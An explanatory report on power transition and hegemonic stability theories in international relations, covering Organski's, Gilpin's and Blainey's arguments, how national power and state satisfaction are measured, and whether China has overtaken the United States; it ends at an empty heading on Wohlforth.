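# Power transition and hegemonic stability theories: does one dominant power keep the peace?

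## What preponderance, parity and hegemony mean

Power transition theory and hegemonic stability theory are related theories of international relations. Proponents of both argue that the world is safest, or at least best run, when one state is clearly stronger than the rest. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published the first version in 1958. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a similar case about the world economy in 1973, and the political scientist Robert Gilpin combined economics and war in one account in 1981. Organski was arguing against a much older idea, the balance of power, whose modern defenders are mostly realists. Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to enforce promises, so each state has to look after itself.

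Balance-of-power realists hold that a state too strong for others to check will eventually use its strength against them, so rough equality keeps the peace. Power transition theorists hold that a clearly dominant state has little need to fight and its rivals have little hope of winning, so war comes when a challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant state.

Both claims are plausible for a single pair of rivals. Suppose states A and B both want a border province that neither holds, worth 100 units to each. A war would do 30 units of damage to each side, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power. If A is three times as strong as B, it has a 75% chance of winning, so an attack is worth 75 − 30 = 45 to A. An attack is worth 25 − 30 = −5 to B, so B has no reason to start a war. If B catches up with A, each has an even chance of winning, and an attack is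 worth 50 − 30 = 20 to either. Realists emphasize that A's expected gain from attacking has fallen by more than half, while power transition theorists emphasize that B now has a reason to attack.

If the cost of war rises to 60, the example supports the realist. At three to one, A still gains 15 by attacking, but at equal strength both sides would lose 10, so neither attacks. The example is crude, since A and B never talk or consider splitting the province, but it shows the difficulty. A state may attack because it is stronger, or because it has become strong enough to hope to win, and equality weakens the first motive while strengthening the second.

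### The terms

*Preponderance* means that one state, or one side, is clearly stronger than its rivals. *Parity* is rough equality between two states or coalitions, and Organski's school often treats a challenger as having reached parity once it has 80 percent of the leader's power. An *overtaking* occurs when one state's power passes another's. These three terms describe only relative power, but a *hegemon* must be both strong enough and willing to set and enforce the main rules of the international system. Between the world wars, the United States had by far the largest economy and declined to run the system, so it was economically preponderant but not a hegemon.

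*Unipolarity* means that a system has one great power, which need not control any other state. A bipolar system has two great powers, and a multipolar system has three or more. Scholars disagree about how strong a state must be to count as a great power. John Mearsheimer, a realist, counts a state if it could seriously resist the strongest one in an all-out conventional war. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tried to derive a threshold from history instead. She took the great powers that historians broadly agree on for 1820 to 1990 and compared each one's GDP with that of the leading state of its day. The typical great power had between 17 and 45 percent of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27 percent. The Soviet Union's GDP peaked at about 44 percent of America's, and it competed with the United States globally for decades.

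Parity and polarity can give opposite descriptions of the same period. The Cold War was a time of American preponderance by the 80 percent rule but bipolar by the count of great powers. Power transition theorists can therefore credit preponderance for the forty years without a war between Washington and Moscow, while realists credit a balance of power, which is one reason the case has not settled the debate.

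### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. The first is whether pairs of states, or *dyads*, fight less often when they are unequal in power than when they are equal. This question covers Bolivia and Paraguay as much as China and the United States, and it compares pairs at a given moment. The second is whether, when one great power overtakes another, a war between them follows. Only a handful of states are relevant to this question. The third is whether a world with one leading power has fewer wars in total than a world with two or several.

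A yes to any of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Unequal pairs of states could be peaceful on average while a unipolar world is violent, since its leader has many weak states within reach. Lind reports that scholars disagree about whether unipolarity is peaceful. William Wohlforth argues that the single great power is so visibly strong that few rivals try to balance against it or miscalculate. Others, including Kenneth Waltz, warn that its advantage will tempt it to use force against smaller countries. Both views could be right, the first about wars between the leader and its rivals and the second about wars against smaller countries. Likewise, two states that have long been equal may have learned to live with it, unlike two that have only just become equal.

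Even for pairs of states, which side starts a confrontation is a separate question from whether one occurs. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on the statistical study of conflict, examines both using data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014, with allowance for distance, shared borders, major-power status and the years since the pair's last confrontation. It finds that the stronger state is more likely to start a confrontation, as realists expect, and that more lopsided pairs had fewer confrontations, as power transition theorists expect. The chapter doesn't reconcile these findings, but they may be compatible, because lopsided pairs may seldom fight and the stronger side may start more of the fights that do occur. In both analyses, though, the balance of power changed the predicted chance of a confrontation by a negligible amount, so neither finding is strong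 support for its theory.

This report also distinguishes peace from order. Peace means few wars, and order means working rules, such as open trade, usable money and a lender in financial crises. Kindleberger's claim is about order, while Gilpin's covers both. Evidence about tariffs or bank runs does little to show whether a dominant power prevents wars, because peace and order can exist separately. Between 1929 and 1933 no two great powers fought, but world trade collapsed. In the decades after 1945, trade among the Western economies opened steadily under American leadership while the United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam.

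### Measuring power

Answering these questions requires a way to measure power. The simplest measure is gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Organski proposed a close relative, gross national product, in 1958. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) give the reasoning in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, a working paper from Organski's school: power depends on how many people a state has and how much each of them produces, and a government that feels threatened can turn money into arms.

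There are two ways to convert currencies when comparing countries' GDP. Market exchange rates show what a country's output would fetch abroad. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in local prices, since a haircut or a soldier costs less in China than in America. Market rates are better for valuing imported goods, while PPP is better for valuing what a state buys at home, including most of an army's wages. Lind cites an estimate that PPP conversion would add well over $100 billion to China's military budget.

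GDP in either form overstates the power of poor, populous countries, whose people consume most of what they produce and leave little for the state. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Another group of scholars subtracts from GDP the income that people need for subsistence. Fisunoglu and colleagues distrust this correction, pointing out that North Vietnam, though far poorer than South Vietnam, mobilised its people very effectively. They prefer to weight GDP by political capacity, which they estimate from life expectancy and from how close a government comes to collecting as much tax as it feasibly could.

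Statistical studies of war mostly use something else, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded in the 1960s. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers every recognised state from 1816 to 2022. For each year the project works out a state's share of the world total on six items and takes the plain average:

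CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

A state with a tenth of the world total on every item scores 0.10. All six items count equally, and the formula leaves out technology, skill and the quality of government. It treats a tonne of steel in 2022 the same as a tonne in 1900. According to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026), the project counts only forces ready for combat on 1 January and leaves out reserves and, usually, frontier guards.

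CINC sometimes produces very odd results. Lind notes that it shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology, and ranks India as the third power in the world in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* adds that the Soviet Union still had a higher score than the United States when it collapsed. Scores also change when states join or leave the system, since every share depends on the total. Data errors can also distort scores. A mistyped troop figure more than doubled Russia's score for 2000, from 0.05 to 0.11, until Correlates of War corrected it.

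### Has China already overtaken the United States?

The International Monetary Fund projects a 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China at market exchange rates, according to *The world's largest economies in 2026* in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. On that measure, China's GDP is 65 percent of America's. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China leads by 11.7 trillion international dollars, according to Statistics Times (2026), a data site that uses the same IMF series. An international dollar buys what a dollar buys in the United States, so the American figure stays at 31.8 trillion and China's economy is about 37 percent larger. Here are those two ratios beside some others.

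| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States | Has China overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates, 2026 | 65 | No |
| GDP at PPP, 2026 | 137 | Yes, around 2015 |
| CINC, 2007 | 140 | Yes, in 1995 |
| GDP × GDP per head, 2023 | 36 | No |
| GDP × political capacity, 2019 | near parity | Not quite |
| Military spending, early 2020s | 32 | No |

The percentages for military spending and for GDP times GDP per head come from Lind, and the dates of overtaking come from Fisunoglu and colleagues. The Strategy Bridge dates parity between China and the United States on CINC to only 2004, so sources disagree on the date even for a single index. The CINC scores behind the table (0.199 for China, 0.142 for the United States) are old, but there is no sign that the order has reversed since. In 2021, Fisunoglu and colleagues described China on this index as "towering over the United States",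 and rejected the index partly for that reason.

The market-rate figure can change a lot within a few years. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center put China's GDP at 10 percent of America's in 2000 and 78 percent in 2021, almost exactly the level at which Organski's school begins to speak of parity. By 2026 the ratio had fallen to 65 percent, though China's real output did not shrink. It grew by 5.0 percent in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports, and the projected rate for 2026 is still about double the American one. Prices and exchange rates must account for the fall, and it seems odd to say that a country lost a sixth of its relative power because its currency weakened and its prices stayed flat.

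The choice of measure matters because a theorist who can pick it after the event can make the theory fit almost any outcome. If PPP is the right measure, the overtaking that power transition theorists worry about happened a decade ago and no war followed. They would then have to argue that the danger lasts well beyond the overtaking, or that China accepts the existing order more than it appears to. By market rates, the dangerous period has not properly begun. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, use a broader measure of capabilities and find that the overtaking most often comes in the early 2040s in their scenarios.

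Attempts to choose a measure of power on principle are circular. Fisunoglu and colleagues dismiss CINC because it shows China passing the United States in 1995, which few people would say happened. Lind tests her measures by whether they reproduce the scholars' list of great powers. Both rely on expert opinion about who was strong to decide which measure is good. This is a reasonable way to discard the worst measures (CINC looks like one, at least for recent decades), but it cannot settle a close choice between PPP and market rates. Lind argues that overtaking is the wrong benchmark, since great powers have mounted serious challenges from much further behind.

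The problem is smaller for studies of many pairs of states. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that the common measures all correlate strongly, and even an imperfect index is enough to show that Brazil is stronger than Uruguay. Errors matter most when two large states are close in power but very different in kind, which is the case that power transition theory is about.

### Counting wars

Most of the evidence also relies on one definition of war. The Correlates of War project counts an interstate war when the regular forces of at least two recognised states fight a sustained conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths among the combatants within twelve months. Civilian deaths do not count towards the threshold. The rule gives researchers a consistent list across two centuries, but it leaves out smaller clashes, even serious ones. The list excludes the 1969 fighting between Chinese and Soviet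 troops on the Ussuri river because too few soldiers died, although both states had nuclear weapons. Many studies therefore look instead at militarised disputes or confrontations, which include threats and smaller clashes and are far more common. However, a factor that predicts border skirmishes may not predict world wars.

Wars between great powers are rare partly because there are few great powers. The historians' list that Lind uses has between five and eight at any time since 1820. Five states make 10 pairs and eight make 28, whereas a world of 190 states has nearly 18,000. With so few great powers, one overtakes another perhaps a few times in a century. A dataset of pairs also records the First World War several times, once for each pair of great powers that fought each other, although these were hardly independent events.

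With so few cases, the decision to count one state as a great power can change the record. Singer and Melvin Small counted China as a great power after 1950, which makes the Korean War, where Chinese and American armies fought for more than two years, a great-power war. Organski and Jacek Kugler left China off their list, so by their count no great powers have fought each other since 1945.

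## Organski's theory that war comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up

Organski set out his theory in *World Politics* (1958), a university textbook. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and his former student Jacek Kugler refined the theory and tested it on the record of great-power wars. It concerns only the strongest country in the world and any great power that might catch up with it. Organski thought that the largest wars start between those states and that other countries join later.

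### The pyramid of states

Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top, the other great powers below it, then the middle powers, and many small powers at the base. The dominant power built the international order, usually after winning a major war, and benefits most from it. This order consists of the rules and habits by which states trade, borrow, draw borders and settle disputes. After 1945, for example, the United States had the world's main reserve currency, a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest vote in the International Monetary Fund.

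Other states can benefit from the same order. Britain lost first place to the United States, but it had a Security Council veto and an American promise to help defend it. It had little reason to want new rules, so in Organski's terms it was satisfied. A dissatisfied state thinks that the rules favour others and that it would get a larger share of the benefits by rewriting them. Organski thought states were dissatisfied mainly because they had grown strong after others had already divided up the benefits. Germany became Europe's leading industrial power only after Britain and France had taken many of the most valuable colonies.

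Most dissatisfied states are too weak to overturn the international order, though they can complain or attach themselves to a stronger sponsor. Strong, satisfied states could do great damage but don't want to. Peace therefore depends on the few states that are both strong and dissatisfied. Only the prospect of losing deters such a state, and that prospect fades as it catches up with the dominant power. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack shortly before catching up, while *The War Ledger* placed the attack afterwards.

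Organski thought a challenger could overtake the leader without war. He expected less danger if the challenger's potential was so great that the leader saw no point in resisting, the rise was slow enough for both sides to adjust, the leader was willing to make concessions, or the two countries were already friendly. The United States overtook Britain under roughly these conditions. Organski also foresaw China's rise when China was still very poor, but Kim and Gates (2015) write in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

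These qualifications are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test. If a challenger overtakes the leader and no war follows, one of the four conditions will usually seem to have held.

### How a challenger catches up

Organski argued that industrialisation shifts power between countries, and he divided a country's development into three stages. During *power potential*, most people farm, output per head is low and the government reaches few of its subjects, so even a huge population yields little power. *Transitional growth* begins when the country industrialises. Productivity rises, people move to cities, and the government learns to tax and conscript them. In *power maturity*, the country continues to get richer, but more slowly, and its share of world power may shrink as others industrialise.

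Countries enter these stages at different times, which is why one can overtake another. If they had all industrialised together, their ranking would have depended mostly on population throughout. Organski therefore concluded that his theory applies only to a limited period of history. Before the industrial revolution, no state could outgrow its rivals quickly, and rulers gained power mainly through alliances and conquest. Once every country has industrialised, rapid overtaking should become rare again.

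*The War Ledger* expresses a country's power as a product of three things:

power = output per head × population × political capacity

The first two terms multiply to give total output, but writing them separately shows how much depends on population. In 1958 China had nearly four times as many people as the United States, so it needed a little over a quarter of American output per head to match the American economy. Britain would have needed more than three times as much output per head as the United States. Organski could therefore expect China to become a rival one day without knowing when its growth would start, and he could rule Britain out.

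Political capacity is a government's ability to get resources out of its own society. Organski and Kugler estimated it by dividing the share of output a government collected in taxes by the share a government would normally collect from that kind of economy. If governments with similar economies collect 20 percent of output and one government collects 25 percent, that government scores 1.25, and its power is a quarter higher than its output alone would indicate. For countries that received foreign aid in wartime, Organski and Kugler multiplied the aid by the recipient's score and added the result to the country's power, reasoning that an ineffective government wastes money from abroad just as it wastes money at home. This helped them explain why South Vietnam lost despite enormous American support.

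A simple case shows how fast growth can change the ranking. Suppose the challenger's economy is half the size of the leader's, political capacity is the same in both, and the challenger grows by 6 percent a year while the leader grows by 2. The ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.06/1.02 each year. It must double for the challenger to draw level:

(1.06 / 1.02)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(1.06 / 1.02) ≈ 18 years

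The challenger reaches 80 percent of the leader's size after about 12 years and is 20 percent ahead after about 23. Organski's school often treats this whole range as parity, so the dangerous period in this example lasts a little over ten years.

Real challengers tend to slow down as they mature. If growth drops to 4 percent when the challenger reaches 80 percent of the leader's size, the challenger catches up after about 24 years instead of 18 and spends about 21 years in the band instead of ten. A leader that slowed its rival at that point would postpone the overtaking but roughly double the dangerous period. By the theory's logic, slowing a rival makes sense only if it keeps the rival out of the band altogether, or if the leader uses the extra years to make the rival more satisfied.

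### How it differs from balance-of-power theory

Organski disagreed with balance-of-power theorists about whether equality is safe, and also about their starting assumption that world politics is anarchic. According to a comparison of the theories on the website E-International Relations, Kenneth Waltz thought that balancing would occur wherever the order was anarchic and states wished to survive. Power transition theorists start from hierarchy instead. Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, in *Power Transition Theory*, describe world politics as a ranked set of nations that cooperate and compete to varying degrees. Most states follow the rules most of the time because the strongest state backs the rules and many states benefit from them.

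The theories also assume different motives. Kugler and Organski, reviewing power transition theory in 1989, wrote that balance-of-power theorists expect states to maximise power, whereas their own theory expects them to pursue net gains, the benefits of a policy minus its costs. On this view, a state may be content with second place if it benefits enough from that position. Canada could build nuclear weapons but gets more from trade and American protection than it would from an arsenal. Their description of balance-of-power theorists fits John Mearsheimer better than Waltz, who thought that states seek security first and that a sensible state often stops short of the most power it could get.

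The theories also differ about what shifts the balance of power. Balance-of-power theorists expect threatened states to restore equality by arming or by forming alliances, which change as threats change. Organski thought this described eighteenth-century Europe fairly well but the industrial world badly. No alliance could undo the growth of German industry or of American farms and factories. He also thought states choose allies largely by how they feel about the international order, so satisfied states stay with the leader and don't switch sides merely to balance power.

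*The War Ledger* offers some evidence for Organski's emphasis on economic growth. Organski and Kugler projected where the economies of the great powers would have been without the world wars and compared the projections with what happened. The defeated countries suffered far more than the victors at first, but returned to their earlier growth paths within about 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor. If it holds generally, defeating a fast-growing challenger sets it back by less than a generation. West Germany and Japan are the best-known examples, though both recovered with American aid and access to American markets, so their recovery may owe a lot to having joined the satisfied countries after the war.

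### Why the theory treats nuclear parity as dangerous

Most people who study nuclear weapons think the weapons have made great-power war less likely. In the standard account, two states deter each other once each could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. It then matters little which state has more warheads. Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might even make the world safer.

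Kugler argued that fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. His explanation is that the United States was satisfied and had no reason to attack. This is a good point but not a decisive one, because the American stockpile was small (about 50 bombs in 1948) and Soviet armies might have overrun Western Europe in response.

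In the late 1980s Kugler and the political scientist Frank Zagare combined the theory with a game-theoretic model of deterrence. They followed a leader and a dissatisfied challenger through five stages and asked at each whether either side would gain by attacking.

| Stage | Balance | Why war is likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leader is far ahead | The challenger would lose, and the leader has no wish to attack |
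| 2 | The challenger is gaining | The challenger can hurt the leader but would suffer more |
| 3 | The two are level | The challenger might win, and the leader still has the strength to resist |
| 4 | The challenger is slightly ahead | The challenger's demands grow, and the leader may still resist |
| 5 | The challenger is far ahead | The old leader can't resist and has to give way |

Peace is secure at the first stage and least secure at the third, when the two powers are at parity. War is not certain even at parity, since two cautious governments could keep deterring each other for a long time. But peace would depend on both staying cautious, and a challenger willing to gamble could end it. Peace at the fifth stage is different because the former leader has to accept an order it did not choose.

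Organski and Kugler concluded that nuclear parity between a satisfied leader and a dissatisfied challenger is unstable, and that proliferation is dangerous. Each time another state acquires nuclear weapons, a dissatisfied country may draw level with a rival it was previously too weak to fight. They also questioned whether deterrence theorists were consistent. If mutual fear of destruction reliably keeps the peace, then giving every state a secure arsenal should end major war, yet almost no government wants its enemies to have one.

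The dispute is over whether relative strength still matters when both sides can destroy each other. A deterrence theorist would say no, because no gain is worth the loss of one's cities, whether the other side has 500 warheads or 5,000. Kugler and Zagare could reply that retaliation is suicidal too. If a challenger seizes something the dominant state values less than its own survival, that state may not carry out its threat, and the challenger may count on that. Logic alone can't settle the dispute, since both arguments depend on how much national leaders will risk in a crisis.

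### The Cold War as a test

The Soviet Union was dissatisfied with an order that the United States had built, and by about 1970 it had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal, yet the two countries did not fight. Defenders of the theory reply that the Soviet Union never overtook the United States in economic output, which they treat as the relevant measure of power. By Kugler and Organski's figures, it produced 21.8 percent of the major powers' combined output in 1980, against 36.6 percent for the United States, which put it at about 60 percent of the American level, well short of parity.

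The reply protects the main theory but weakens the nuclear one. If parity is measured by output, nuclear parity made little difference. If nuclear parity counts, the United States and the Soviet Union spent about twenty years at the most dangerous stage of Kugler and Zagare's model without a war. One peaceful case can't refute a claim about probabilities, but the timing of the crises doesn't support the claim either. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the two came to nuclear war, happened when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Kugler was still writing on the subject in 2023, when he and a co-author published the article *Beyond Deterrence*.

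### Regional hierarchies

Organski's theory covers only one pyramid. In *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* (1995), the political scientist Douglas Lemke introduced the multiple hierarchy model, which proposes that the world also contains many smaller ones. Each region has its own leading state and local order, and a dissatisfied local challenger that draws level should be dangerous for the same reasons as a global one. Bolivia and Paraguay, for example, fought in the 1930s over who owned the Chaco, a dry lowland between them, and this dispute had little to do with which country led the world.

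To identify local hierarchies, Lemke estimated how much of its strength an army would lose on the way to a neighbour's capital, given the distance and terrain. Two states belong to the same hierarchy if each could reach the other with at least half its strength intact. Lemke also assumed that the great powers stay out, since a local leader with a superpower's protection is much stronger than its own resources indicate. He examined Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and concluded that parity and dissatisfaction are associated with war in all of them, though to different degrees. He thought that differences in economic development probably explained the variation.

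DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed power transition research as a whole using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test of whether changes to a theory predict new facts or only explain away facts that don't fit. They judged Lemke's extension an advance but saw signs of decline elsewhere in the programme. Lemke's version does explain less than Organski's about why states are dissatisfied, because the "order" in a small region often comes down to a disputed border.

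### How to tell whether a state is satisfied

For a long time scholars had no way to tell whether a state was satisfied apart from whether it went to war. They classed Germany as dissatisfied because it fought Britain, and the United States as satisfied because it didn't. This was circular, because dissatisfaction was supposed to explain why states fought.

In the 1990s researchers began to measure satisfaction separately. Woosang Kim measured it by comparing the challenger's alliances with the leader's. He recorded what commitment each had made to every country in the system (a defence pact, a neutrality pact, a looser understanding or nothing), then calculated a rank correlation between the two lists. This correlation, called tau-b, runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the challenger's commitments are similar to the leader's. Suzanne Werner and Kugler instead treated a challenger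 as dissatisfied if its military spending was growing unusually fast compared with the leader's.

Alliances and arms build-ups both have weaknesses as measures of dissatisfaction. Before 1914 the United States had no alliances and Britain had few, so their alliance lists looked alike mainly because both were nearly empty. A state may arm out of fear, and states that expect a war arm for it whatever they think of the international order. Even if arms build-ups predict war, that is therefore weak evidence that dissatisfaction causes war.

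Dory (2020), in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)behavior*, makes the more basic objection that the usual measures of satisfaction record how two states get along, when satisfaction is supposed to be a state's view of the whole system and its place in it. These measures imply that allies should not fight, which makes the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria, both members of the German Confederation, hard to explain. They also make it impossible for the leader to be dissatisfied, since comparing the leader with itself always gives a perfect match. But leaders can turn against their own rules. The United States did more than any other country to build the postwar trading system, and later blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until it stopped working in 2019.

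Dory measures satisfaction by how states behave towards international organisations, and finds that this measure helps to predict which states start conflicts. In *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, Gibler and Kang find that the existing measures barely correlate with one another and differ in how well they predict conflict, so studies that use different measures may not be testing the same theory. The measure they use, the interest rate at which a government can borrow, did better in their comparison, but lenders also charge more when they fear a default or a war. Imperial Germany, the school's standard example of a dissatisfied challenger, was borrowing on terms only slightly worse than Britain's just before 1914.

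## Gilpin's theory that a clear leader keeps order until it declines

Organski's theory depends on which states are satisfied, and his followers have had trouble measuring that. Robert Gilpin avoided the problem by borrowing from economics. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he assumed that any state will try to change the international order if it expects to gain more than it would give up. A state that dislikes the order may therefore leave it alone because it doesn't expect a net gain from changing it.

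Gilpin offered this as a plausible account of history and did not claim to have tested it. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) traced the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian who lived through the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BC). Thucydides thought the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, made the war inevitable. The war illustrates most, but not all, of Gilpin's cycle.

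### Expansion until it stops paying

Gilpin argues that a growing state expands until the next gain would cost at least as much as it brings in. Empires once expanded mainly by conquest, while modern powers rely more on trade and investment. Suppose each province brings an empire 10 units of revenue a year, and the first province costs 2 a year to hold, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. The empire stops at the fifth, which costs exactly what it yields. It then collects 50 a year, spends 30 and keeps 20. If no other powerful state can profit from changing this arrangement either, the system is in equilibrium.

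Athens began expanding because it had too many people. The soil around the city was so poor that nobody wanted to invade, and refugees from wars elsewhere added to the population. Athens sent out colonies and paid for imported grain with manufactured goods. After the Greeks defeated Persia, Athens used its navy to build an empire, while Sparta, the leading Greek power until then, withdrew into isolation.

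### Power, prestige and rules

A leading state never controls the system completely, but Gilpin thought it could govern other states to a degree through power, prestige and rules. By power he meant military, economic and technological capabilities. The rules cover diplomacy, war, trade and who owns which territory. The winners of great wars usually write these rules at the peace conference.

Prestige is a state's reputation for power, especially military power. Gilpin compared it to authority inside a country, where most people obey a court without the police having to force them. He drew on the economist Ralph Hawtrey, who argued that if two states know which is stronger, the weaker one yields without a fight. However, judging strength is partly guesswork, since it depends on morale, generalship and luck as well as on money and troops, and only a war can settle serious doubts about it.

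Prestige also lags behind power. Other states may keep deferring to a leader whose strength has begun to fail, and a rising state may get less deference than its strength justifies. Sparta's prestige came from its infantry and from having led the Greeks against Persia, and that prestige outlasted the conditions that had made infantry decisive. Gilpin thought weaker states might also follow a leader because they benefit from its order or share its beliefs, but he considered these motives usually weak. He also thought a leader's legitimacy has very little to do with justice.

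### Why leading becomes more expensive

Gilpin expected that once the leader stopped expanding, the cost of maintaining the order would rise faster than its ability to pay. A rich society tends to spend more of its income on consumption and defence and less on investment, so its growth slows. Meanwhile, rivals become stronger and more expensive to deter. Allies contribute less than their share because they know the leader will defend the order anyway.

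Gilpin quotes a comparison by the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. In the 1860s Britain policed a worldwide empire on less than £30 million a year. After adjusting for inflation, they put this at 1 to 2 percent of average American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. The United States at first paid for its position out of its trade surplus and gold reserves. When the surplus was no longer enough, it also printed dollars, which its allies accepted because they valued American protection and trade.

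The leader's methods also spread to other states. German tribes learned military techniques from the Romans, and the Mongols acquired Chinese metalworking. Latecomers can adopt proven techniques without repeating the failed experiments, and they have fewer old factories to protect. Gilpin thought a leader could at best slow this process. Organski attributed a challenger's rise mainly to its own industrialisation, but in Gilpin's account the leader helps to create its challengers by trading with them, investing in them and teaching them.

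Athens and Sparta fit this part of the theory badly, because Athens did not copy the Spartan army and Gilpin doesn't claim that Sparta went broke defending the Greek order. Power came to depend more on ships, trade and money, and new city walls protected Athens from Spartan infantry. Sparta could not easily adapt because its economy depended on the helots, an enslaved population whose revolt it feared above all. Britain before 1914 is a better example of a leader whose commitments outgrew its resources.

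### What a declining leader can do

A leader in this position can raise more money or reduce its costs. Higher taxes provoke resistance, and the French monarchy's attempt to pay for its rivalry with Britain helped bring on the Revolution. Gilpin preferred innovation, which would let a state do more with what it has, but people who profit from the old methods usually obstruct it. To reduce costs, the leader can attack the challenger before losing its advantage, seek a frontier that is cheaper to defend, or give up some commitments.

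Gilpin thought states seldom give up commitments by choice, even though doing so often looks financially sensible, because retreat damages prestige. Suppose the cost of holding each province in the earlier example rises by half. The empire now spends 45 to collect 50, and the fourth and fifth provinces cost 12 and 15 while yielding 10 each. Abandoning those two would raise its surplus from 5 to 12. But allies may then look for a new protector, and rivals may demand the remaining provinces, which would become more expensive to hold.

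Britain managed this for a while. In the 1890s it gave way to the United States over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, in effect conceding the Caribbean. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. This let it concentrate on Germany, but the two could not agree to end their naval race. Gilpin concluded that leaders will make concessions to preserve a system they lead, but he knew of none that had willingly given up leadership of it to avoid a war.

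### Hegemonic war

As power shifts away from the dominant state, it retains territory, influence and favourable rules that it could no longer win. Bargaining theorists later analysed this mismatch between power and benefits formally. According to Gilpin, states have usually resolved it through a *hegemonic war*, which decides which state or states will govern the system. Nearly every state takes part, and they accept few limits on how they fight. Gilpin thought such a war became likely when states could no longer expand without colliding, when a great power feared that its position would worsen with time, and when leaders began to lose control of events.

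Greece met all these conditions. Most of the Greek world had divided into an Athenian and a Spartan alliance. Athens then issued a decree against the city of Megara, and Sparta feared that if Megara returned to Athenian control, Athens could reach the Peloponnese and help the helots revolt. Sparta sent an ultimatum. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but Gilpin argues that this hardly mattered, because the Spartans believed Athens was still growing and were deciding only when to fight.

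Sparta won the Peloponnesian War, but the fighting exhausted both sides and opened the way for Macedon to dominate Greece. This outcome fits poorly with Gilpin's theory, in which war restores a clear ranking of states. Gilpin allowed that a new order might take time to emerge, as it did between 1919 and 1945.

The list of modern hegemonic wars also varies. In 1981 Gilpin counted the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), the wars of Louis XIV, the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, and the two world wars. In 1988 he named three, leaving out the wars of Louis XIV and treating the Second World War as a continuation of the First. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey of such theories, reports that the political scientist George Modelski counts five "global wars" since 1494, and the Thirty Years' War is not among them.

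Gilpin's own descriptions of the peace after the three modern wars are a bigger problem for his theory, because none of those wars left a single state in undisputed charge of the whole system. After 1648 the European powers conducted foreign policy by the balance of power. After 1815 Britain dominated the seas and world trade, but an equilibrium among several states kept the peace in continental Europe. After 1945 the order rested on two superpowers deterring each other. The three wars are therefore weak evidence that a clear leader kept order afterwards.

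Gilpin acknowledged that his theory couldn't forecast when a hegemonic war would occur, who would start it or who would gain, and that it made no predictions researchers could test. He did not think nuclear weapons had abolished hegemonic war, because governments had entered earlier ones without expecting anything on that scale. In 1981 he thought the American order was under severe strain and that Soviet military power was growing. Ten years later the Soviet Union broke up without a hegemonic war. The theory had not ruled this out, but it would have led a reader to expect trouble from American decline and growing Soviet power rather than from a Soviet collapse.

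### Blainey on disagreement about strength

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made Hawtrey's point the centre of *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength and end when fighting has brought them to agree. Besides troop numbers, governments judging their chances consider how outsiders will behave, how united the enemy is, whether they can afford a war and what they remember of the last one. In 1914 governments on both sides expected to win, and many people expected a quick victory.

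Suppose, for example, that two states dispute a province worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. If both think A has a 75 percent chance of winning, A expects 65 from a war and B expects 15. These add up to 80, so they can divide the province in a way that leaves both better off than fighting. But if B thinks its chance is 50 percent, it expects 40. A still expects 65, so the total is 105, and no division of the province can satisfy both.

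Blainey concluded that a clear preponderance of power tends to promote peace, and that peace tends to last longer after a decisive victory than after an indecisive one. France and Germany did not fight for 43 years after Germany's victory in 1871. Many eighteenth-century wars ended less decisively, and the same powers were soon fighting again. The First World War is a difficult case for him because Germany clearly lost but was at war with the same main opponents 21 years later. His defenders can reply that German rearmament and divisions among the victors had made it uncertain again which side was stronger. That is plausible, but such uncertainty is easier to identify in hindsight.

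Blainey's argument supports preponderance only indirectly. In the example, the two states could also reach a deal if both thought their chances were exactly even, since each would expect 40 from a war. Agreement about their chances prevents the war, whatever the balance of power. A large gap in power helps because it is harder to misjudge than a small one. A rising challenger therefore need not be dangerous if both sides can see how far it has risen, whereas Gilpin and Organski regard the rise itself as a source of danger.

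### Wohlforth on American unipolarity

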